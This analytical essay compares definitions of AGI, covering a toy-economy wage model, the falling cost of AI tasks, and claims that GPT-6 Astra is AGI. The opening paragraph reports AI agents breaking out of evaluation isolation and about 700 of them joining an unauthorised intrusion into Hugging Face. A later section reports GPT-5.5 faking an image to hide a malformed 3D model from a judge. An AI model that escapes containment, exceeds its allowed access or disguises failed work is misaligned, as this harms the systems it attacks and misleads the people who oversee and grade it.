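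AI can also have some effects before businesses adopt it or reorganise their work. Imas and colleagues describe an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 AI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other during a cybersecurity evaluation, found a way to communicate. About 700 of them took part in an unauthorised intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the intrusion depended on how well people had isolated the agents, which is part of the environment. That's true, but people have to decide how strong the isolation should be, which makes it more important to know the agents' capabilities in advance.

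The reply justifies measuring capability, but it doesn't show that one particular level should be called "AGI", because the ability to do desk work comes in degrees, as contagiousness does. Narayanan and Kapoor may therefore be right that AGI is not a sharp milestone, though their argument doesn't make capability definitions useless.

### Fourteen workers and a machine

*Organizing Intelligence* uses an imaginary economy to trace the link between capability and its effects step by step. Each worker, human or AI, has a *capability profile*, a list of scores for different skills and for coordination, the ability to work well with others. The number of people is fixed, but firms can rent as many copies of the AI as they like, paying for each one.

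The main example has two skills, coding and writing, and 14 people. The last two columns show wages as multiples of the cost of running one AI copy.

| Worker | Coding, writing | Coordination | Number | Wage without AI | Wage with minimal AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder | 9, 1 | 0.75 | 6 | 4.15 | 2.90 |
| Writer | 1, 9 | 0.75 | 6 | 4.15 | 2.90 |
| Coordinator | 1, 1 | 0.97 | 2 | 2.41 | 1.30 |

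A firm's *competence* is the harmonic mean of its members' average scores in each skill, so imbalance between skills lowers it. A coder working alone, who scores 9 in coding and 1 in writing, has a competence of 2 ÷ (1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8. A team with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 in each skill, so its competence is 5. Imas and colleagues call this "mosaic intelligence".

For a firm with *m* workers, competence *L* and average coordination *c*, the model gives

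output per worker = L × e^(1.75m/(1+m)) × (1+m)^(c−1)

The middle factor is the benefit of dividing the work, which levels off as the firm grows. When *c* is below 1, the last factor is a loss from meetings, misunderstandings and conflicting aims that grows with the firm. Output per worker peaks at a size of 1.75/(1−c) − 1.

Without AI, the best arrangement is two firms of seven people, each with three coders, three writers and a coordinator. Each firm makes 91 units and sells them at 0.30 each. The revenue of 27.3 just covers the pay of six specialists at 4.15 each and a coordinator at 2.41.

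Now a "minimal AGI" arrives. Its competence (about 1.69) and coordination (about 0.78) match the averages for the 14 people when each works alone. AI-only firms also work best with about seven members. At that size, the formula gives just under 5 units per copy. Each copy costs 1 to run, so a unit costs about 0.20. Anyone can rent more copies, so competition pushes the price down to that level.

People in well-matched teams still produce far more per head than the machines, so all 14 keep their jobs. But their product sells for less, so wages fall by 30 percent for coders and writers and by 46 percent for coordinators.

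The losses are smaller when measured by how much of the firms' product wages can buy. A coder's pay still buys about 14 units after the price drop, while a coordinator's buys about 6, down from 8. Any test based on falling wages would therefore have to specify whether it adjusts for cheaper goods.

Imas and colleagues stress that their model's scenarios are not forecasts. They chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism and call the output formula "a little 'ad hoc'". The model can show that an outcome is consistent with a set of assumptions, but not that real wages will fall by 30 percent, or at all.

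Even so, the model counts against using job losses to recognise AGI. Imas expects AI to affect wages before it affects employment. Radio Radio's *Intelligenza artificiale, "Prima dei posti di lavoro a cadere saranno gli stipendi"* (2026) reports that stable employment is therefore weak evidence that AI isn't affecting the economy.

Jobs can also disappear suddenly while an AI stays at the same broad level of capability. In another run, Imas and colleagues raise what people can get outside these firms from 0.25 to 1, so nobody will work for less than 1. They give the AI a score of 4 in both skills and slowly improve its coordination. At about 0.85, AI-only firms become cheaper than human ones, and all 12 coders and writers lose their jobs at once. The AI is still a minimal AGI, because it doesn't beat the best people at their own skills and its coordination stays below 1.

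With the outside option back at 0.25, those same 12 people keep their jobs even when the AI has just become superintelligent (better than every person at both skills and at coordination), because they accept low enough pay to be worth hiring. A test based on coders' and writers' jobs could therefore count the minimal AGI as AGI but reject the superintelligence. In a separate long-run model, Restrepo (2025) finds that people may keep some "supplementary" work that growth doesn't depend on, so a test that requires machines to do all work might never be met.

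### Does the model define AGI by its effects?

In November 2026 Imas wrote that he, Koh and Legg define thresholds such as minimal AGI "based on how they transform the economy". This seems to make economic effects part of the definition, which would be a big change for Legg, whose earlier definitions concern only what a machine can do.

The claim is accurate for one of Imas and colleagues' thresholds. When an AI's coordination passes 1, larger AI firms always produce more per worker, so in a very large market a single giant firm takes over. They call such an AI "supercooperative" and draw the line at 1 because the economy changes there. Their companion essay, *The Economics of Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), also emphasises coordination thresholds, which tests of a single AI agent don't measure. The threshold at 1 is a partial answer to Narayanan and Kapoor, because it marks a level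 of capability with special significance, at least in theory.

Even here, a machine qualifies because of its coordination score. The expected effects determine what score it needs, but they don't have to occur. If a law prevented the giant firm from forming, the AI would still be supercooperative.

The paper sets the threshold for minimal AGI by comparison with people, not at an economic turning point. Its example requires a machine to match or exceed the average person's standalone competence and coordination, without exceeding the best people in every skill or reaching a coordination of 1. A more general definition later in the paper places minimal AGI within the range of average profiles that human teams can have.

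The general definition and the example's definition don't quite match. A human team with an average coordination of 0.78 has coding and writing scores that add up to almost 9. The example's machine scores about 1.7 in each, a total of only 3.4, so the general definition, taken literally, would exclude it. The general definition would include an exact copy of one coder, which the example's definition narrowly excludes because the copy's coordination score of 0.75 is below average. The definitions differ only about ability, and neither involves profits, wages or jobs.

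Neither version includes the rental cost either. Suppose a copy of the machine in the example cost 2 to run instead of 1. At the original price of 0.30, the nearly 5 units it makes would sell for about 1.5, so no firm would rent it. Wages would stay at 4.15 and 2.41, and the machine would have no effect on the economy, but it would still be a minimal AGI by the example's definition.

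## How fast the price of a given capability falls

In the economy that Imas and colleagues imagine, no firm would rent a minimal AGI if each copy cost twice as much. But AI prices fall quickly, so such a machine might soon become cheap enough to rent. If that takes only a few months, it hardly matters whether the definition of AGI includes a price, but if it takes 20 years, the machine would count as AGI throughout that time only under a definition that ignores price.

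### The length of the wait

Suppose a system can do everything that AGI requires but costs R times as much as a human, and the price of that capability falls by a factor of g each year. After t years, the capability costs R / g^t times as much as a human. The two costs are equal when g^t = R, so

t = ln(R) / ln(g)

The 10,000-dollar system costs about 167 times as much as a worker at 60 dollars an hour. The table shows the wait in years for that system and for two other starting points.

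| Starting cost, as a multiple of human cost (R) | g = 4 | g = 5 | g = 10 | g = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 167 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 5.0 | 4.3 | 3.0 | 1.8 |

The formula assumes that the price falls at a steady rate and that human labour always costs the same. The second assumption has a fairly small effect. If wages halved in the meantime, the machine's price would have to halve once more, which takes about four months at g = 10 and six months at g = 4. HLMI's requirement that machines beat workers at *every* task has a larger effect. Undercutting a clerk who earns 6 dollars an hour, instead of a professional who earns 60, takes another year at g = 10 and another 1.7 years at g = 4.

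The rate of decline is much harder to pin down, because published estimates of g run from less than 2 to several hundred.

### Price per token and price per task

Some studies track the price per token, and others track the cost of a whole task. A task's cost is roughly the number of tokens it uses times the price per token, so it can rise even as the token price falls if the task uses enough additional tokens.

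Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27 percent of them. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. The total cost fell only about threefold, so each of GPT-5.2's tokens must have cost almost three times as much. Comparing token prices alone would therefore miss the fall in the cost of reaching that score.

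Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Price of Progress* that reasoning models can cost more overall despite a lower price per token, because they work through a problem at length before answering.

Even for a single model, tokens don't all have the same price. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down the cost of a coding agent at Kimi K3's list prices. With the model set to think briefly, its output made up 3.6 percent of the tokens but 54 percent of the cost. About 90 percent of the tokens were cached input, which is much cheaper because the model has already processed it.

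The cost condition is about tasks, since an employer pays for finished accounts, however many tokens they take. The most dramatic price falls are measured per token, which limits what they show about the cost of a task. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reports, from Stanford's AI Index, that the price of GPT-3.5-level performance fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. Zhu's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) notes that Epoch AI's first study of the subject, which also used token prices, estimated falls of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. Epoch AI now says that this study "isn't ideal evidence", partly because it doesn't account for reasoning models.

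### Estimates of the cost per task

In a newer estimate, *The Plunging Price of Thought* (2026), Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI found that the cost of a fixed level of performance falls by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year, according to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* describes their method. For five tests of maths, science and games, they identified the cheapest model that could reach each score at each point in time, taking into account how many tokens it used. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI's o3 got about 81 percent of a science test right at a cost of $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for $0.0004 a question.

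The decline slows as a capability ages. On average, the cost of a given score falls by 66 percent a quarter when a model first reaches it and by 32 percent a quarter two years later. This slowdown could occur even if new capabilities kept getting cheaper as fast as before, though Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* suggests that AI progress may be slowing. The decline may slow because the first company to offer a capability can charge a premium until competitors catch up, but Emberson and Roodman did not test this explanation.

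The early rate is the relevant one for a new AGI, at least at first. A fall of 66 percent a quarter is about 75-fold a year, while 32 percent a quarter is less than 5-fold. If the rate slowed smoothly from the first to the second over two years and then stayed there, a system that started at 10 times human cost would match it in about seven months, instead of the eleven it would take at a steady 13-fold a year. A system that started at 1,000 times human cost would take a little under three years either way, because the slowdown would cancel out the fast start.

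Gundlach and colleagues calculated the cost of running entire tests between April 2024 and November 2025. They left out any model that cost more and scored lower than an earlier one, then estimated how fast the price of a given score fell.

| Test | Yearly fall in price | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| AIME (maths) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
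| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 |

The software test is the closest of the three to a paid job, but its estimate is the least certain because it rests on only 13 data points. If prices fell 4.7-fold a year, a thousandfold gap would close in 4.5 years. It would close in two years at the top of the interval and never at the bottom, because prices would be rising.

Rates also vary within a single subject. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) compares the cost of using models with the cost of a human expert. Gundlach and colleagues cite its finding that the cost of using models fell about 24-fold a year on one maths test and only about 3-fold a year on another.

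### A much slower price index

Zhu's estimate is far lower, at about 40 percent a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a 95 percent interval of 10 to 59 percent. He built a price index for the whole market by estimating each model's capability from its scores on many benchmarks, then measuring how the posted price of a token changed at constant capability. At 40 percent a year, a thousandfold gap would take more than 13 years to close.

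This result depends heavily on the period. Two months, February and September 2025, account for half of the total change, and the index did not fall from January to July 2026. Starting one month later reduces the yearly fall to 35 percent. Adding August 2026 raises it to 52 percent, but Zhu collected that month's prices from a different source and leaves them out of his main result.

Zhu's results differ from Emberson and Roodman's partly because he includes expensive models as well as cheap ones. That can't be the whole explanation, because even when he tracked only the cheapest model above a certain level of capability, its price fell by just 37 or 57 percent a year, depending on the level. The studies also cover different periods and tests, and his prices are per token.

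Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task, but his revised paper withdraws the result from its first version. He now has three price series with different starting months. Two rise and one falls, and none is precise enough to rule out the opposite trend. The main problem is that he had only one count of the tokens each model uses per task, from the summer of 2026, and had to apply it to every earlier month. His data also include only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Emberson and Roodman's study, so he concludes he can't test their finding.

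| Estimate | What it follows | Yearly fall | Years to close a thousandfold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emberson and Roodman | Cheapest way to reach a given score | 13-fold | 2.7 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a test at a given score | 5- to 10-fold | 3.0 to 4.3 |
| Zhu, whole market | Price per token at constant capability | 1.7-fold (40 percent) | 13.5 |
| Zhu, same models over time | Each model's own price per token | 1.07-fold (7 percent) | 99 |

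The first two rows are the better guide for the cost condition, because an employer who needs a certain standard of work can choose the cheapest model that meets it, and pays for all the tokens that model uses. Zhu's index instead measures what the market as a whole charges for capability. His work is still a good reason for caution, since it shows how much the estimated rate of decline can change with the choice of months and tests.

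### The billion-dollar workload

Genewein and colleagues make a more conservative estimate, that the price falls fourfold each year. They multiply yearly gains of about 1.5-fold from hardware and 3-fold from better algorithms, and round down. At that rate, an AI workload that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years, $15,000 in eight and just under $1,000 in ten.

If people could do the same work for $1 million, the machine would start out 1,000 times as expensive as they are. Even at the slowest of these per-task rates, it would meet the cost condition after five years and cost a thousandth as much as people after ten.

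Genewein and colleagues caution that the trends might last only another five years, and that much useful work might require more advanced AI, which might need larger models and much more computing power. New computing capacity could also go to AI research instead of serving customers. They still think it highly plausible that what today's AI can do will become cheap and widely available.

### What could keep an AGI expensive

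Newer models can need more computing, a problem Ord studies in his work on AI agents. To compare tasks of different lengths, one can divide an agent's cost by the hours a person would need. An agent that spends $300 on a task that would take a person five hours costs $60 an hour. If its cost rises faster than task length, each hour of work gets more expensive as agents take on longer tasks.

Ord argues that recent training methods help mainly by letting models make good use of longer outputs, which customers pay for each time they use the model. Epoch AI agrees that this can be a significant cost at first. But it objects that all the models in Ord's cost analysis were state of the art when they came out, so the analysis shows what the newest abilities cost but not how long they stay expensive. If copying the web interface of a complex economic model cost $50,000 when an AI could first do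 it, Epoch AI calculates that the price would be $500 two years later at the fastest rate of decline it considers plausible.

Gundlach and colleagues find that the price of a fixed score falls, while the cost of running the best available model on the same tests rises 3-fold to 18-fold a year. They use an example to show how both can happen. If computation becomes 10 times cheaper, but a slightly better score needs 100 times as much of it, the new record score costs 10 times as much as the last one.

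Redwood Research measured how long a task can be before an agent's chance of finishing it within a set fraction of the human cost falls below 50 percent. The fractions ranged from 1/4 to 1/32. Agents fail more often at longer tasks, but when they succeed, they are more likely to stay within budget. This helps explain why a budget barely slows the trend towards longer tasks. The result is encouraging for anyone who expects cheap AGI, though costs can't be compared for tasks that no agent can finish at any price.

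Rising frontier costs would still raise the starting price. If they grew 3-fold a year and the first AGI arrived in three years, it would cost 27 times as much as at today's frontier cost. At g = 10, that would add 1.4 years to the wait. If frontier costs grew 18-fold a year instead, they would add 3.8 years.

Scarce chips and power could slow the fall in price. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, although the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. Tom's Hardware reports that energy and hardware prices rose steeply in 2026. If the computing needed for a task fell tenfold each year while the price of computing doubled each year, the cost of the task would fall fivefold a year, and a thousandfold cost gap would take 4.3 years to close instead of three. Scarcity would have to raise computing prices much faster than that to keep the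 gap open for decades.

Cheaper chips don't reduce the time a person needs to check the machine's work. For the earlier machine that needed an hour of checking per run, the price of a run has to fall from $5,000 to $324 to match a person's $480, which takes 1.2 years at g = 10. If each check took five hours, the price would have to fall to $84, which takes 1.8 years. If each check took seven hours, checking alone would cost $525 per accepted result, and the machine would be too expensive even if it ran for free. Checking is therefore the hardest of the three obstacles to overcome, at least until machines become reliable enough to need less of it or can do some of it themselves.

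The measured rates also may not apply to AGI, because they come from tests, and developers can train models to do well on tests. In Emberson and Roodman's data, costs fell faster on tests without randomised elements, which are easier to train for. Small models can also learn to imitate the answers of large ones, but Epoch AI warns that heavily trained imitators tend to be brittle, and that there may be a size below which no model can do general work. When Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's tasks in November 2026, none met its standard for an employee, so nobody can yet measure how fast the price of employee-level work falls across a whole job.

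### Different dates or different systems

If the price of AGI-level work falls as fast as test costs do, the two kinds of definition differ mainly in the date they give for AGI. If prices fall 5-fold to 13-fold a year, a system that costs 1,000 times as much as a human would be followed by one at human cost within about three to four years. That gap is much shorter than the 56 years between the two dates in the latest AI Impacts survey, but a government or a large company could still use an AGI for years before most employers could afford one.

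However, the same system would rarely meet both definitions. Zhu found that a model's own price hardly changes after release and that almost all of the decline comes from new models. If the price of the 10,000-dollar system fell 7 percent a year, it would take more than 70 years to reach 60 dollars an hour. A cheaper successor would reach that price long before then. Someone who uses a capability definition and someone who adds a cost condition could therefore soon agree that AGI exists, but never agree that the first system was AGI.

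Rising frontier costs would create a more lasting division only if the ability that people want kept rising too. The abilities of a typical person today are a fixed target, so once a machine reaches them, competitors can work on matching it more cheaply. But in contests such as cyber-defence, last year's ability may be useless at any price because attackers have it too. Governments and large companies might then always pay for the newest and most expensive systems, while everyone else used cheap ones that were good enough for ordinary jobs. A definition based on capability alone would cover both kinds of system, while one with a cost condition might cover only the cheap ones. For the hardest of those contests, however, comparing a system's cost with a human wage would no longer be meaningful, because people could not do the work at any wage.

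## Claims that AGI has arrived, judged by each definition

None of the best-known claims that AGI has arrived compares a machine's price with a human worker's wage. Two are based on generality and one on making money. Greg Brockman does not specify a definition in his claim about GPT-6 Astra.

### Generality with and without a required level

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig of Stanford announced in a 2023 essay that AGI had arrived. Their evidence was that language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Musser reports that Agüera y Arcas treats generality and level of intelligence as separate dimensions, so a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Agüera y Arcas suggests that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains a much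 broader capacity, because predicting the next word well requires a lot of knowledge about the world as well as grammar.

In people, language and reasoning can be separated, since someone who loses language through brain damage can still play chess or do maths. Agüera y Arcas answers that language models have no clean separation between the two, which is a fair reply because a machine needn't be organised like a brain. But his standard for AGI is very easy to meet, because a machine that attempted everything and did most of it badly would qualify.

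In February 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California San Diego set a higher standard in a comment in *Nature*. As Erika Johnson explains in the university's account, they require breadth across domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and strong performance within them. They sort the evidence into three tiers:

1. Basic literacy and adequate conversation.
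2. Gold medals at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
3. Revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

They judge that the best language models have reached the first two, and they don't require the third because few people reach it. They also reject economic conditions outright, since they regard speed, efficiency and profitability as possible results of general intelligence, not as part of its definition.

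Chen and his colleagues argue that nobody masters every field and that people have false memories too, so gaps and errors can't disqualify a machine. This answers anyone who demands perfection, but it is less convincing as a defence of the second tier, because an olympiad medal is good evidence of general ability only in people, whose abilities tend to correlate. A medallist can almost certainly remember on Friday what a colleague explained on Monday. The same inference is much weaker for a model like GPT-5, which got full marks for mathematics and zero for storing new memories.

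Vannacci raises a different objection in *AI and the human mind* (*Nature*, 2026). He argues that engineers already know that language models work through the statistical optimisation of next-word prediction, and that this mechanism explains their behaviour without any need to infer intelligence. To establish AGI, he would want evidence of behaviour that the known mechanism can't fully explain. It's hard to see how any machine could provide this, since its mechanism produces everything it does. If neuroscientists fully explained how neurons produce a mathematical proof, nobody would conclude that mathematicians weren't intelligent.

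### A billion-dollar company

In March 2026, months before Astra's release, Jensen Huang told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI had already arrived and suggested that existing systems could create and run billion-dollar companies. Exame (2026) observes that this definition prioritises economic value, which favours companies like Nvidia that supply the industry's hardware.

Huang's standard resembles Suleyman's online retail test with a target a thousand times larger, and a system could meet either one by luck. A single success also wouldn't show that the system has broad abilities, because the company might sell one popular game. Huang's claim is hard to check because it is about what systems *could* do, so it could be true even if no such company exists.

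### Brockman and the "AGI era"

At Astra's launch on 3 September, Brockman told reporters, "Welcome to the AGI era," according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Fortune (2026) reports that he connected the new era with computer use, an AI's ability to operate a computer as a person does. He also said that AGI had arrived piece by piece rather than in the one big moment he had once predicted.

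Journalists at the launch attributed different definitions to OpenAI. Fortune wrote that the company had once defined AGI as an automated system that can do *all* economically valuable work at least as well as humans. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) used "generally smarter than humans", which doesn't mention work. OpenAI's charter requires AGI to do *most* economically valuable work. A reader judging whether Astra qualified therefore had three quite different standards to choose from.

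A model's ability to use a computer is a good reason to expect it to do more paid work, since most desk jobs involve software, but operating the software is only part of the job. In OpenAI's demonstrations, Astra formatted a legal contract and filled in a draft tax return from a wage statement. A lawyer also has to decide what the contract should say, and an accountant has to notice when a client has forgotten to mention a second income.

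### Learning unfamiliar games

The best evidence about Astra's ability to learn comes from ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's set of unfamiliar games. Players get no instructions and have to discover the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all the games. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, "as efficiently as a human can", so how much experience a player needs matters as well as whether the player wins.

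ARC Prize tested Astra in two set-ups:

- The *Standard harness* gives every company's models the same minimal interface. A model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, so it plays rather like a person who has a notebook but forgets everything else.
- The *Provider Adapter harness* uses features that OpenAI designed for Astra. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses a long history to make it manageable.

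Astra's best scores were 62.7 percent with the standard set-up and 99.9 percent with the adapter. The gap was wider with its reasoning effort set to "none", when it scored 35.2 and 96.7 percent. This suggests that much of Astra's trouble in the standard set-up came from losing track of earlier work.

The adapter is arguably closer to how people play, since they remember their earlier moves, but the standard harness is better for comparing models. The Next Web admits that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9 percent, achieved with the adapter, with the 7.8 percent that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 percent on the standard harness, so a fair comparison still shows a very large improvement.

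ARC Prize measured human efficiency by testing about 500 members of the public and taking the median number of actions among those who completed each level. With the adapter, Astra used 51.7 percent fewer actions per level on average. OpenAI quotes ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt as saying Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark".

ARC Prize nevertheless says it is "not claiming that it is AGI", and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". These statements are consistent with Kamradt's. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, so success at them doesn't show that Astra could learn *any* human skill. They also don't require a player to keep learning over months, as a new employee must.

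### Two tests of paid work

Two tests from 2025 use real work, and their results look very different. *GDPval*, by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), uses tasks that professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote based on their own jobs. *Remote Labor Index*, by Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), uses whole projects collected mostly from freelancers, including architectural plans, animated adverts and product designs.

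| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320 from 44 occupations, of which professionals graded 220 | 240 projects in 23 categories of work |
| Average human time | About 7 hours | 28.9 hours |
| Judging | Professionals in the same occupation compare unlabelled work by models and people | Three evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to the freelancer's |
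| Best first result | Claude Opus 4.1, 47.6 percent wins or ties | Manus, 2.5 percent accepted |
| Best later result | Roughly 74 percent wins or ties | Claude Fable 5, 15.8 percent accepted |

The Remote Labor Index figure comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The center's *AISN #76* gives 16.1 percent for the same model, a difference of less than one project. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3 percent and GPT-5.5 6.3 percent. These results do not include Astra.

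The company Artificial Analysis runs a version of GDPval that has more recent scores. Claude Opus 5.5 leads its *GDPval-AA v2.1* with 1,866 points, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder with 1,857. These are Elo ratings, like those used in chess, so they rank the models against one another and don't show how models compare with professionals.

The two tests differ partly because GDPval gives the model everything it needs in a single request. GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the requests so that it had to work out where to find the data and how to approach the problem. GDPval excludes work that requires talking to other people, and the Remote Labor Index excludes work with clients and teams, but the Remote Labor Index's projects are longer and include a lot of visual design. For example, Fable 5's redesign of an engagement ring looked far better than earlier attempts but still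 had crude, unprofessional prongs.

Neither test is a fair sample of all paid work. The 15.8 percent may understate what AI can do in an ordinary office, because a system could keep accounts very well and still fail to design a ring. The 74 percent may overstate it, because office work also involves finding out what the task is. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on both tests to correlate with real usefulness, but warn that the tasks are too self-contained for high scores to show that AI can automate whole professions.

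Human judging also matters. An automated judge that the Center for AI Safety built and tuned on earlier models accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted only 6.3 percent. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a good-looking picture of a bathroom, and a judge who looked only at the picture would have missed that the actual 3D model was malformed.

### What the work costs after checking

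Patwardhan and colleagues also compared costs. A professional's work on one of the 220 tasks cost $361 on average. Using GPT-5 cost about 76 cents, 474 times less, but a professional also had to review the result, at an average cost of $86.

If the professional tries the model once and redoes the work whenever the result isn't good enough, the average cost is

model's bill + review + (1 − win rate) × professional's cost

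GPT-5's win rate was 39 percent, so the cost is $0.76 + $86 + 0.61 × $361, or about $307. The saving shrinks from a factor of 474 to 1.18.

| How many times cheaper than a professional working alone | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Counting only the model's bill | 5,172 | 474 |
| One try, then a person redoes failures | 0.90 | 1.18 |
| Repeated tries until one is good enough | 0.53 | 1.63 |

GPT-4o was far cheaper to run than GPT-5, but it won only 12.5 percent of the time, so using it cost more than doing the work without it. Cheaper computing would hardly change these results. Even a free model that never failed would still need the $86 review, so the cost of the work could fall by a factor of at most about 4.2 unless the review gets shorter.

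The estimate for GPT-5 could be wrong in either direction. Graders most often rated its losing work "acceptable but subpar", so a less demanding customer might not redo it. But they rated about 3 percent of its failures as catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis. The calculation leaves out the cost of such mistakes, as well as any review of the professional's own work.

These savings don't show that GPT-5 met a cost condition, even on these tasks. In the one-try case, a person still did the work 61 percent of the time, so the savings compare a professional using the model with one working without it. HLMI requires *unaided* machines to do the tasks better and more cheaply.

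Mazeika and colleagues use a different measure, "autoflation", which is the fall in the total cost of their set of projects when a buyer uses the cheapest acceptable method for each. The formula has no separate term for checking, and it excludes the cost of failed attempts. Suppose ten projects cost $600 each from freelancers, and an AI attempts all ten at $100 each but succeeds at only one. Autoflation counts $100 for that project and $5,400 for the other nine, a saving of about 8 percent. A buyer who didn't know in advance which attempt would succeed would pay $1,000 for the ten attempts plus $5,400 for freelancers. The total of $6,400 is almost 7 percent more than hiring freelancers for all ten.

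Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 a project and a success rate of 15.8 percent. The average price of a project was about $633, so even with free checking, an accepted result would cost more than a freelancer's if the average attempt cost more than $100. The Center for AI Safety gives the budget but not the average spending, so these results don't show whether Fable 5 was cheaper.

The cost of human work can also be measured in more than one way. ARC Prize paid its game testers $115 for a 90-minute session, or about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses. It also calculated the cost of the electricity their brains would have used, about 0.067 cents per game. The electricity figure is relevant to comparing energy efficiency, but a cost condition should use the testers' pay, since employers pay for people's time.

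### The verdicts on Astra

The table applies the main definitions to Astra. "Cannot be told" means the evidence described here doesn't settle the question, even if one answer looks more likely.

| Definition | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Generality alone (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig) | Met | Even the models of 2023 met it |
| Breadth and depth (Chen and his colleagues) | Met | They judged that earlier models already qualified |
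| Goertzel and Pennachin | Cannot be told | Astra learns unfamiliar games, but these don't test self-understanding or self-direction |
| Legg's minimal AGI | Cannot be told | Benchmarks can't replace the months-long search for failures that he proposed |
| Full marks on ten mental abilities (Hendrycks and his co-authors) | Cannot be told | The scores described earlier are for GPT-4 and GPT-5 |
| Any human skill, learned as efficiently (ARC Prize) | Cannot be told | Astra matched people at learning games, which are a small part of human skill |
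| OpenAI's charter, counting desk work only | Cannot be told | Astra has no result here on whole projects, and Fable 5 failed about 84 percent of them |
| Virtually any cognitive task at human cost or less (Davidson) | Cannot be told | Neither its ability nor its cost across whole jobs is known |
| HLMI | Not met | It requires every task, including physical work such as roofing |
| A billion-dollar company (Huang) | Cannot be told | He claimed an ability without specifying a test |
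| Ability to earn about $100 billion in profits | Cannot be told | The answer depends on a forecast of sales |
| 10 percent world growth (Nadella) | Not met | The world economy is not growing nearly that fast |

Astra clearly meets two of the definitions, neither of which has an economic condition. But four of the definitions that leave it unclear whether Astra is AGI have no economic condition either, so removing such a condition isn't enough to establish that AGI has arrived.

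The judgment about desk work could change quickly. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixfold in less than a year, and Astra might do much better than Fable 5. But Astra would have to more than triple Fable 5's score to do most of the projects to a professional standard.

### Which disagreements would survive a free Astra?

If Astra cost nothing to run and used no electricity, it would meet any limit on running costs, and anyone who had declined to call it AGI only because of its computing costs would have to change their mind. Someone who also required profits or economic growth might still refuse, and Chen and his colleagues would still think that person mistaken. The two sides could agree on every test score and disagree only about whether economic results belong in the definition.

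Other disagreements, such as the one over continual learning, would remain because they concern ability. Neither Agüera y Arcas nor Chen and his colleagues require a system to build up knowledge over months, so they could call a free Astra an AGI even if it forgot each day's work, but Hendrycks and his co-authors could not.

Reliability is partly an economic matter, since unreliable work needs more checking, but the disagreement would remain even if checking were free. Chen and his colleagues rightly say that human error doesn't rule out intelligence, but models differ from people in when and how they fail. A nurse who occasionally invents a diagnosis is more worrying than one who occasionally forgets a name, and someone could reasonably require an AGI to avoid errors like invented diagnoses, whatever its price.

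People also disagree about which humans a machine has to match. ARC Prize compares Astra with members of the public, while GDPval compares models with professionals who average 14 years of experience. A system with ability between those two levels would pass the first comparison and fail the second, however little it cost.

Aguilera Briones provides some evidence that non-economic disagreements of this kind matter. Using sources from 2024 and 2025, he tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under a definition based on task performance. It failed under "Levels of AGI", the test of ten mental abilities and Chollet's approach. None of these three requires paid work, a low price or profits, so people can reject a claim of AGI without considering what the machine costs or earns. The economic definitions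 gave no clear answer because he had no evidence that machines had replaced human labour. These are again one researcher's verdicts, on evidence older than Astra, so they may have changed.
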